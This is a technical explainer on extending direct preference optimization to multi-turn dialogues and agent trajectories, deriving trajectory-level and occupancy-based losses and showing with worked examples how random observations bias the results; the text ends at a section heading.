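# Multi-turn extensions of direct preference optimization

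## What is direct preference optimization, and what changes when there are several turns?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred to the other. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, in a single stage much like ordinary supervised learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method for one prompt followed by one answer. In conversations and tool-using tasks, however, the model writes something, a user or a program responds, the model writes again, and the verdict may come only at the end. Since 2024 researchers have proposed many extensions to such cases, and much of their disagreement stems from one step in the original derivation.

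Preference training usually follows two other stages. Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers produces one that follows instructions, but neither stage contains information about which of two plausible answers people would prefer. The older method of adding this information is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons, fit a separate reward model that scores each answer, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO as holding four models in memory at once (the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward) and needing fresh answers at every gradient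 step. DPO needs only the model in training and the reference copy.

### The single-turn derivation

The derivation starts from an assumption about how people compare things. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the gap between the two scores:

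$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. The rest of the argument depends on the fact that adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

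DPO also takes over the objective of RLHF. Call the model a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, meaning a probability distribution over answers given a prompt, and call the frozen copy the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The aim is high reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

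The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to answers unlike any that the judges compared, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

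This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimize the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

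We now minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. But the normalizing term $Z(x)$, called the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up.

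Rafailov and colleagues got round it by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is a log-ratio (the difference between the two logarithms), scaled by $\beta$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizing the likelihood of the judges' choices gives the DPO loss:

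$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big), \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over the pairs in the dataset, with $\rho_\theta$ standing for the log-ratio of the policy in training.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5 + 0.3e + 0.2e^2 \approx 2.79$, and the optimal policy gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The log-ratio of C is $\log(0.53/0.2) \approx 0.97$ and that of B is $\log(0.29/0.3) \approx -0.03$. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z \approx 1.03$, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

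When training on the pair in which C beat B begins, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training raises C to 0.3 and leaves B at 0.3, the margin inside the sigmoid becomes $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, the implied chance that C wins becomes 60%, and the loss falls to 0.51. At the optimal policy, the margin is 1 and the implied chance is 73%, matching the Bradley-Terry probability. But if the data contain only this one verdict, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin without limit. The margin settles at 1 only when many judges compare the two answers and about 27% of them choose B.

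Real training runs use a smaller $\beta$. The default was 0.1 in the original experiments, which covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the summarization test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### Offline, iterative and online training

The loss does not depend on who wrote the answers, so developers can choose where the pairs come from. In offline training, the dataset is fixed before training begins. In iterative training, developers train on a dataset, use the resulting model to generate new answers, have a judge label them, and repeat for a few rounds. In online training, the current policy generates new answers throughout training.

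*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places offline and online training on a single scale, $s$, the number of parameter updates between each time the answer-generating model receives the newest weights. Offline training has $s = \infty$, online training has $s = 1$, and the paper calls anything in between semi-online. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.4% of the problems in the Math500 test before this training. Offline DPO raised that to 53.7%, DPO with $s = 100$ to 58.9%, and online DPO to 58.7%. The gap between offline and online training was wider on open-ended instructions, where the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with $s = 10$, and 83.1% with $s = 1$. Most of the gain over offline training came from having some fresh data, and having it at every update added very little.

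Those tasks all had one answer per prompt. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that iterative DPO consistently beat the offline form, but it describes repeated generation and labelling as a serious computational burden even with one answer per prompt. With several turns, each fresh sample is an entire conversation or task attempt, and someone or something has to play the user, so leaving the offline setting is likely to take more resources.

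### Turns, observations, states and trajectories

Suppose a traveller asks a chat assistant for a weekend plan in Lisbon. The assistant asks whether any children are coming. The traveller says there are two, aged four and seven, and the assistant sends a plan. Each of the assistant's two messages is a turn, which is one complete output of the model, after which something else responds. The traveller's reply is an observation. The state before the second turn is everything in the model's context at that point, which is the request, the assistant's question and the traveller's reply. The trajectory is the complete dialogue from request to plan.

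A tool-using task has the same structure, except that a program takes the place of the user. Suppose the model has to add up the primes below 50. It reasons briefly and writes Python code that calls a primality test without importing it, and the interpreter returns an error message. The model adds the import, the interpreter returns 328, and the model states the answer. This exchange has three turns and two observations. Each turn may contain reasoning as well as an action, a format known as ReAct.

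In symbols, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, write a trajectory as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, o_{H-1}, a_H)$$

with $a_h$ for the model's turns and $o_h$ for the observations. Each new state is the old one with the latest turn and observation added, $s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h, o_h)$.

The model neither writes nor controls the observations, although they sit in the same stream of text as its turns. The traveller might have answered that no children were coming, or changed the destination. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the user's reply as a random draw from a distribution outside the policy. Within a single answer, the model's choice of token (a word or piece of a word) fully determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added.

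The probability that a policy assigns to its own part in a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each given the state before it. Observations are context and contribute no factor to this product, so implementations mask the observation tokens, leaving them out of the sum of log-probabilities. Without the mask, training on the prime-number task would also adjust the probability of the interpreter's error message, which the model never has to produce.

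### Training only the last reply

The easiest way to use DPO on dialogues is to treat everything up to the final user message as one long prompt and compare two candidate final replies. Gao and colleagues describe this as common practice, and note that Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, did it with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each of the dataset's 170,000 dialogues ends in a pair of replies with a label for the better one. For the dialogue evaluation, Rafailov and colleagues used only the test conversations with a single exchange, so their results provide little evidence about longer ones.

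The shortcut lets existing software run unchanged, and the mathematics stays sound because both replies follow the same history, so the normalizing term still cancels. In a tool-using task, the same method freezes the record after, say, two turns and two observations, then compares candidates for the third turn.

Under this scheme, however, both candidates in the Lisbon dialogue are plans that come after the question about children. The loss adjusts the probability of the plan but not of the question that made a good plan possible. The data include no comparison between a dialogue in which the assistant asked and one in which it guessed. Judging each turn by itself would not fully fix this, because a clarifying question can look worse than a confident generic plan until the rest of the conversation is available. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues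 that comparing entire conversations captures long-term effects of individual turns that a judge of single turns may miss. Another weakness is that some other policy generated the earlier turns, so the model never trains on histories it generated itself, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

### From single answers to whole trajectories

The alternative is to let the judge compare complete trajectories and to train on every turn in them. Research on robotics and control had already produced preference methods without a separate reward model. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) name two of these as forerunners in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, but both methods accept only pairs of equal length, and a language agent's attempts at a task rarely have the same length.

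For such agents the work began in earnest in March 2024, when Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, applied the DPO loss to whole attempts at shopping on a simulated website, running elementary science experiments and doing household chores in text-based worlds. Expert attempts took between about 5 and 14 turns on average, depending on the environment. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the expert trajectories and then had it try every training task once. Where the environment gave the two attempts different rewards, the higher-scoring one became the preferred trajectory and the other the rejected one; ties went in the bin. The loss has the familiar form, with log-ratios summed over all of the model's turns:

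$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

The improved agent could then go back to the tasks and collect new failures, which makes the method iterative in the sense above.

This trajectory-level loss remains in use. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it offline to agents that carry out long research tasks on the web. A language model scores several attempts at each task, and pairing each of the two best with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses the same loss but criticizes its supervision as coarse, because a single judgment applies to every turn in the trajectory.

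Researchers disagree about whether the loss follows from the original derivation. Song and colleagues justified it by replacing the single answer in that derivation with the whole trajectory. The normalizing term then depends only on the task instruction, so it cancels between the two attempts. This treats the trajectory as though the model had written all of it, including the observations. Within months, Shi and colleagues objected that the normalizing term depends on the state, and two attempts at a task share only their starting state.

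## Why does the normalizing term fail to cancel over several turns?

Shi and colleagues take the formula for a single answer and apply it to every turn. The reward for a turn $a$ in a state $s$ is then

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

Adding this up over an attempt at a task gives the summed log-ratios plus one normalizing term for every state. Two attempts at the same task begin in the same state, so $\log Z(s_1)$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one total from the other. From the second turn on, the attempts have different histories, so their states have different normalizing terms. The number of terms also differs if one attempt takes five turns and the other fourteen. Shi and colleagues conclude that the terms cannot cancel as long as the penalty applies to the policy, so they instead penalize changes in the states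 and turns that the policy visits.

The formula is correct for a single turn whose reward arrives immediately, but a conversation with several turns is a different problem. In the Lisbon dialogue, the judge rates only the finished conversation, so asking about children and guessing both earn an immediate reward of zero. With zero reward, the single-turn formula makes $\pi^*$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the assistant would ask exactly as often as it did before training. A policy that is optimal over the whole conversation asks more often, because a good plan is easier to write once the user has answered.

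### Working backwards from the last turn

Over several turns, the aim is a high reward for the complete trajectory, minus the penalties of all its turns:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big(r(\tau) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big)$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked this out for the tokens of a single answer, and Xiong and colleagues did so for turns with observations between them. The method starts at the end. Nothing follows the last turn, so the single-turn solution is correct there, and it tells us how much reward, net of the penalty, the best policy can expect from each possible final state. Averaging that figure over the observations that might follow the second-to-last turn gives the worth of that turn. The same step then repeats back to the prompt:

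$$Q_H(s_H,a_H) = r(\tau), \qquad Q_h(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big) \;\text{ for } h < H$$

$$V_h(s_h) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_h)\, e^{Q_h(s_h,a)/\beta}$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s_h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_h)\, e^{(Q_h(s_h,a) - V_h(s_h))/\beta}$$

$Q_h$ is the soft Q-value of a turn, and $V_h$ is the soft value of a state. "Soft" means that the logarithm of summed exponentials replaces the maximum, which it approaches as $\beta$ goes to zero.

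Comparing the last line with the single-turn solution shows that $V_h(s_h)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of that state's normalizing term. Every state has its own normalizing term, as Shi and colleagues said, but the term now measures how promising the state is, which is also what the previous turn gets credit for.

In the Lisbon dialogue, suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the traveller's answer is certain in advance. The reference policy asks half the time and guesses half the time. After asking, it chooses evenly between a plan with reward 3 and a plan with reward 0; after guessing, it chooses evenly between a plan with reward 1 and a plan with reward 0. The soft value is then about 2.36 after asking and 0.62 after guessing. These are the logarithms of two different normalizing terms, and the gap of 1.74 between them would distort the comparison under the single-turn formula. The first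 turn offsets this gap under the optimal policy, which asks 85% of the time, so that the log-ratio of asking exceeds the log-ratio of guessing by the same 1.74. Over both turns, the total log-ratio is 1.18 for the dialogue that ends in the plan with reward 3 and −0.82 for the one that ends in the plan with reward 1, a difference of 2 that exactly matches the difference in reward.

### What is left after the turns are added up

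Taking logarithms in the last line of the recursion gives $Q_h - V_h$ as the scaled log-ratio of each turn. When we add these up, the value of each new state meets the Q-value of the turn before it. The Q-value is an average over the observations that could have come, while the state contains the observation that did come, so a difference can remain. Xiong and colleagues write the result as three terms:

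$$r(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}}_{A} + \underbrace{V_1(s_1)}_{B} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big)\Big)}_{C}$$

$A$ is the sum that a language model can compute. $B$ is the value of the first state, which both trajectories share, so it cancels just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did for single answers. $C$ is the transition-noise term, which measures how much better or worse the observations turned out than expected at the time. It generally differs between the two trajectories, so it generally does not cancel.

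If the history determines every observation, the expected value and the actual value are the same, and $C$ is zero. This holds for the tokens inside a single answer. Xiong and colleagues argue that it also holds for most mathematical problem-solving with a code interpreter, since the same program returns the same output. The judge's preference then depends only on $A$, and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the trajectory-level loss, which they call M-DPO:

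$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(A_\theta(\tau^w) - A_\theta(\tau^l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, with $A_\theta$ for the sum $A$ after that replacement. The preferred trajectory $\tau^w$ and the rejected one $\tau^l$ may differ in length, since no normalizing terms are left to count. This is the loss that Song and colleagues had already used. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is identical to the one obtained by simply plugging trajectory probabilities into DPO. What they add is a derivation and a condition, namely that the loss is valid only when $C$ is zero. (Their printed formula subtracts the preferred trajectory from the rejected one, which would train the model towards the worse attempt. The order above matches the loss in *From r to Q*.)

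So the number of states is not an obstacle in itself. The derivation above is exact when the history determines the environment's responses. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no loss function can rigorously optimize the objective in "multi-turn dynamic environments", at least if that phrase includes such environments.

Their objection does apply to losses that compare turns from different states without adding up the rest of the trajectory. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* proposes one that pairs turns from a successful and an unsuccessful attempt by how similar their states look, then applies the DPO loss to each pair separately. In the Lisbon example, comparing only the second turns would compare the plan worth 3, with a log-ratio of 0.64, to the plan worth 1, with a log-ratio of 0.38. The log-ratios differ by 0.26, while the rewards differ by 2, because the other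 1.74 belongs to the first turn. The labels for that pair would therefore have to reflect how much each turn improved on the prospects of its own state, rather than a Bradley-Terry comparison of the two plans' rewards.

That improvement, $Q_h - V_h$, is the advantage of a turn. It partly answers the complaint that the trajectory-level loss applies one verdict to every turn alike, because at the optimum individual turns or tokens have different log-ratios even though the judge rated only the whole. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a DPO-trained model of 2.8 billion parameters. They took a summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's log-ratios changed mainly at the false words. The test is qualitative and covers tokens within a single answer, so it doesn't measure how well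 log-ratios identify errors across turns.

A policy in training is not yet optimal, so the three-term identity does not describe it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, May 2024) extended the identity to any policy, again for environments without randomness. The summed log-ratio equals the reward, minus a constant for the starting state, plus an error for every step. Each error is the difference between the Q-value implicit in the policy and the Q-value justified by the reward and the next state. Training pushes these errors towards zero as it brings the summed log-ratios into line with the judges' verdicts. Xie and colleagues also warned that the DPO objective is unsuitable for random environments without further changes, because the identity then no longer holds for each trajectory.

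### How large the noise can be

Xiong and colleagues give a bound on the remaining term. With probability at least 0.9,

$$|C| \le 4\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{H-1}^2}$$

Each $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, given the state and the turn just taken. The differences between these values and their expected values average zero and are uncorrelated across turns, so their variances add. If every turn has the same variance, a dialogue with four times as many observations has noise with about twice the standard deviation.

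The variance is in the value of the next state, not in its wording. A traveller might write "two kids, four and seven" or "yes, we have a 4-year-old and a 7-year-old", but the prospects for a good plan are the same either way, so this randomness adds nothing to $C$. Randomness matters when the reply changes how well the conversation can go, for example when a customer turns out to have already cancelled the order, or when a search engine happens to return the one useful page.

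### A safe reply and a risky one

The following example is invented. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the reference policy chooses between a safe reply and a risky reply with equal probability. The policy has no choice to make in the second turn. The safe reply always leads to a reward of 1. The risky reply leads to a reward of 8 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

On average the risky reply earns 2, so the Q-values are 2 and 1, and the optimal policy takes the risk with probability $\sigma(2 - 1)$, about 73%. The three terms of the identity then have these values:

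| Trajectory | Reward | Log-ratio ($A$) | Value of first state ($B$) | Transition noise ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | −0.62 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Risky, good outcome | 8 | 0.38 | 1.62 | 6 |
| Risky, bad outcome | 0 | 0.38 | 1.62 | −2 |

The model wrote the same reply in both risky trajectories, so they have the same log-ratio, but their rewards differ by 8. That difference comes entirely from the transition noise, which is 6 with probability 1/4 and −2 with probability 3/4, so it averages zero.

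Now let a judge compare safe trajectories with risky ones, following the Bradley-Terry model and looking at the rewards that actually resulted. When the risk pays off, the risky trajectory wins with probability $\sigma(7)$, about 99.9%. When it doesn't, the risky trajectory still wins with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 27%. The overall share of wins is

$$0.25 \times \sigma(7) + 0.75 \times \sigma(-1) \approx 0.45$$

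The trajectory-level loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability that the risky reply wins equals the share of comparisons it actually wins, which is 45%. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the trained policy chooses the risky reply 45% of the time. Training has therefore reversed the preference, because the risky reply is better on average but is now less likely to be chosen. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the risky reply would still win 45% of them even with unlimited data.

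The noise averages zero in rewards, but the judge's choices depend on those rewards through the sigmoid, which flattens out for large leads. A lead of 7 points wins 99.9% of the time, barely more often than a lead of 3, which wins 95%. The preference data therefore reflect little of the good outcome's value but almost the full size of the frequent narrow losses. Pairs in which both attempts took the risk can't correct this, because their two log-ratios are equal under any policy and so contribute no gradient.

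A smaller $\beta$ makes the error larger. At the common setting of 0.1, the optimal policy would take the risk more than 99.99% of the time, because the weaker penalty lets it favor the reply with the higher average reward more strongly. A policy trained with the loss on the same labels would take the risk about 12% of the time. Many agent datasets also drop the Bradley-Terry judge and always prefer the attempt with the higher reward, as Song and colleagues did. The risky reply then wins only the 25% of comparisons in which it pays off, so with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy would take the risk 25% of the time.

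The error can also favour risk. Suppose instead that the risky reply earns 2 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, while the safe reply always earns 1. The risky reply's average is −0.2, and with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy chooses it 23% of the time. Minimizing the loss on Bradley-Terry labels would raise that to 66%, because each −20 outcome counts as at most one lost comparison, however bad it is.

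A method that uses log-ratios can still work when observations are random. Gao and colleagues have the model restart from one shared state, sample two replies, and play each conversation to its end. They then fit the difference between the two log-ratios to the difference between the two final rewards, using a squared error. The normalizing term cancels because both replies start from the same state, and minimizing the squared error makes the fitted difference equal the average reward difference. In the safe-or-risky example, the reward difference is 7 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages 1, which gives the correct 73%. But the method needs a numerical score for each conversation, and a record of which conversation a judge preferred doesn't provide one.

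### Why the shorter derivation hides the problem

Song and colleagues' original justification, with the whole trajectory as a single answer, seems to avoid the difficulty altogether. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* still relies on it in September 2026, in a setting where the trajectory also contains the outputs of tools and of a separate verifier. The closed-form solution is

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

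The cancellation is algebraically correct, but $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)$ here includes the probabilities of the observations, so the solution reweights the environment's responses along with the model's turns. In the safe-or-risky example, it would put more than 99% of the probability on trajectories in which the risky action succeeds, even though training the model cannot change that action's 25% chance of success.

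Researchers in control theory met this problem well before DPO. They had recast the choice of actions as a question of probabilistic inference over whole trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that in a random environment this produces an optimistic policy, which behaves as though it had an unrealistic degree of control over what happens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the backward step behind such a policy. In the notation used here, and with the reward only at the end, it reads

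$$Q_h(s_h,a_h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big(e^{V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})/\beta}\big)$$

This recursion averages the exponentials of the values when it should average the values themselves, so it gives unlikely good outcomes far too much weight. The Q-value of the risky reply becomes 6.6 instead of 2, and the resulting policy would choose the risky reply 99.6% of the time.

The trajectory-level loss doesn't produce that policy either. The trained model and the reference model face the same environment, so the observation probabilities cancel inside each log-ratio, and the policy can't score a good outcome above a bad one after the same reply. The derivation gives 99.6%, the loss trained on Bradley-Terry labels gives 45%, and the correct figure is 73%. The three methods agree when the history determines the observations, which may be why work on tools still uses the shorter derivation.

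Xiong and colleagues say that their loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy in conversations with a person, or with another language model playing one. They suggest training a separate model to predict soft values, using it to estimate $C$ for each trajectory, and subtracting that estimate inside the loss. They leave this for future research and note that it would make direct preference learning harder to distinguish from the reinforcement learning it was meant to replace.

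## Does constraining visited states instead of the policy solve the problem?

The usual penalty compares the policy with the reference policy in each state separately, so every state has its own normalizing term. Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), proposed by Shi and colleagues, instead compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each turn there. This gives a single distribution over all states and turns, which needs only one normalizing constant.

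### The occupancy measure

Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the state-action occupancy measure. For a policy $\pi$ and trajectories of $T$ turns, numbered from 0, it is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{P_0(s,a) + \gamma\, P_1(s,a) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} P_{T-1}(s,a)}{1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}}$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that a model following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at turn $t$ and responds with $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later turns count for less, and the denominator makes the values sum to one. In the Lisbon dialogue with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first turn makes up 53% of the total and the second 47%. A reference policy that asks about children half the time therefore gives that question an occupancy of 26%.

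The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a model copies expert demonstrations. The demonstrations cover few of the states that follow a mistake, so a model that makes one may act almost at random afterwards and drift further from the demonstrations, a problem known as compounding error. Shi and colleagues argue that a penalty on occupancies counteracts this by favouring actions that lead back to states the expert visited. A robot that strays from a corridor can go back to it, but a language agent can't return to an earlier state in this way because its state is its whole history. If a shopping agent opens the wrong product page and then goes back to the search results, the detour stays in its context, so its state doesn't match any state in an expert trajectory without that detour.

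### From one constant to a loss

With the new penalty, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}}\big(r(s,a)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)$$

This looks like the single-turn problem with pairs of states and turns in place of answers. Shi and colleagues therefore take over its solution and solve for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta \log Z$$

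$Z$ is now a constant, but it still doesn't cancel when the trajectories have different lengths. The discounted sum of rewards over $T$ turns contains $\beta \log Z$ multiplied by $1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}$, which equals $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this discounted length is 4.1 for a trajectory of five turns and 7.7 for one of fourteen, so subtracting the first total from the second leaves a term of $3.6\,\beta \log Z$. DMPO divides each trajectory's total by its discounted length, so that each contains $\beta \log Z$ exactly once and the subtraction removes it.

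The occupancies themselves are hard to compute, because they depend on how the environment responds. Only their ratio matters, though. A state that contains its whole history can arise at only one point and by only one route, so its occupancy is proportional to the probability of that route. As in the ordinary loss, the observation probabilities drop out of the ratio. What remains is the sum of the log-ratios of all turns so far. (The printed formula for the occupancy leaves out the latest turn's own probability, but the final loss includes it.)

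The first turn therefore appears in the sum for every later state, while the last turn appears only once. Collecting the terms gives the DMPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

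$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

This is the trajectory-level loss of the previous sections, except for the weights $\phi$. No choice of $\gamma$ gives all turns equal weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights in a five-turn attempt are about 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, meaning no discounting, they become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first turn counts.

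### What the new penalty amounts to

Shi and colleagues concede that the optimal occupancy in their formula may be unattainable, because each state consists of the previous state, the turn and the observation. In the Lisbon dialogue, for example, first and second turns each make up half the total occupancy if there is no discount. Only the final plan earns a reward, so with $\beta = 1$ the formula multiplies the occupancies of asking and guessing by $1/Z$, and that of the best plan by $e^3/Z$. First turns then make up 14% of the total and second turns 86%. No policy can produce this split, because every two-turn dialogue has one first turn and one second turn.

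Occupancy measures are constrained because a model can act in a state only as often as earlier turns and observations lead there. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had already derived a preference loss from an occupancy penalty, using extra terms called Lagrange multipliers to account for these constraints. When the history determines the next state, the multipliers cancel along each trajectory except at the starting state, which both trajectories share. Nika and colleagues also assume that trajectories never end, so lengths do not differ and their loss does not divide by length.

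For language agents, the effect of the penalty is easier to see directly. If all trajectories have $T$ turns, putting the ratio of occupancies into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi(t,T)\; \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)$$

So the occupancy penalty is the old policy penalty with a different strength at each turn. The backward recursion from the previous section still works if $\beta\,\phi(t,T)$ replaces $\beta$ at turn $t$, and it gives the same three terms, with weighted log-ratios in $A$. The DMPO loss is therefore exact for this penalty when all trajectories have the same length and the history determines the observations, even though the formula it came from generally doesn't describe a real policy. In the Lisbon dialogue with $\gamma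 = 0.9$, the resulting policy asks about children 88% of the time, compared with 85% under the ordinary penalty. After asking, it chooses the better plan 99.8% of the time instead of 95%, because the penalty on the second turn is less than half as strong.

The ordinary trajectory-level loss is already exact when the history determines the observations. When it doesn't, transition noise arises, and DMPO does not correct for it. In the earlier choice between a safe reply and a risky one, the first turn has weight 1 under both losses. The second turn offers no choice, so its log-ratio is zero whatever its weight. Both losses therefore have the same minimum, and a policy trained with either one on the same Bradley-Terry labels takes the risk 45% of the time instead of the correct 73%.

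Attempts of unequal length also remain a problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second turn has a weight of 0.76 if the attempt ends after five turns and 0.87 if it ends after fourteen. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the attempt's final length, which may still be undecided when the model takes that turn.

### Is the discount or the division by length at fault?

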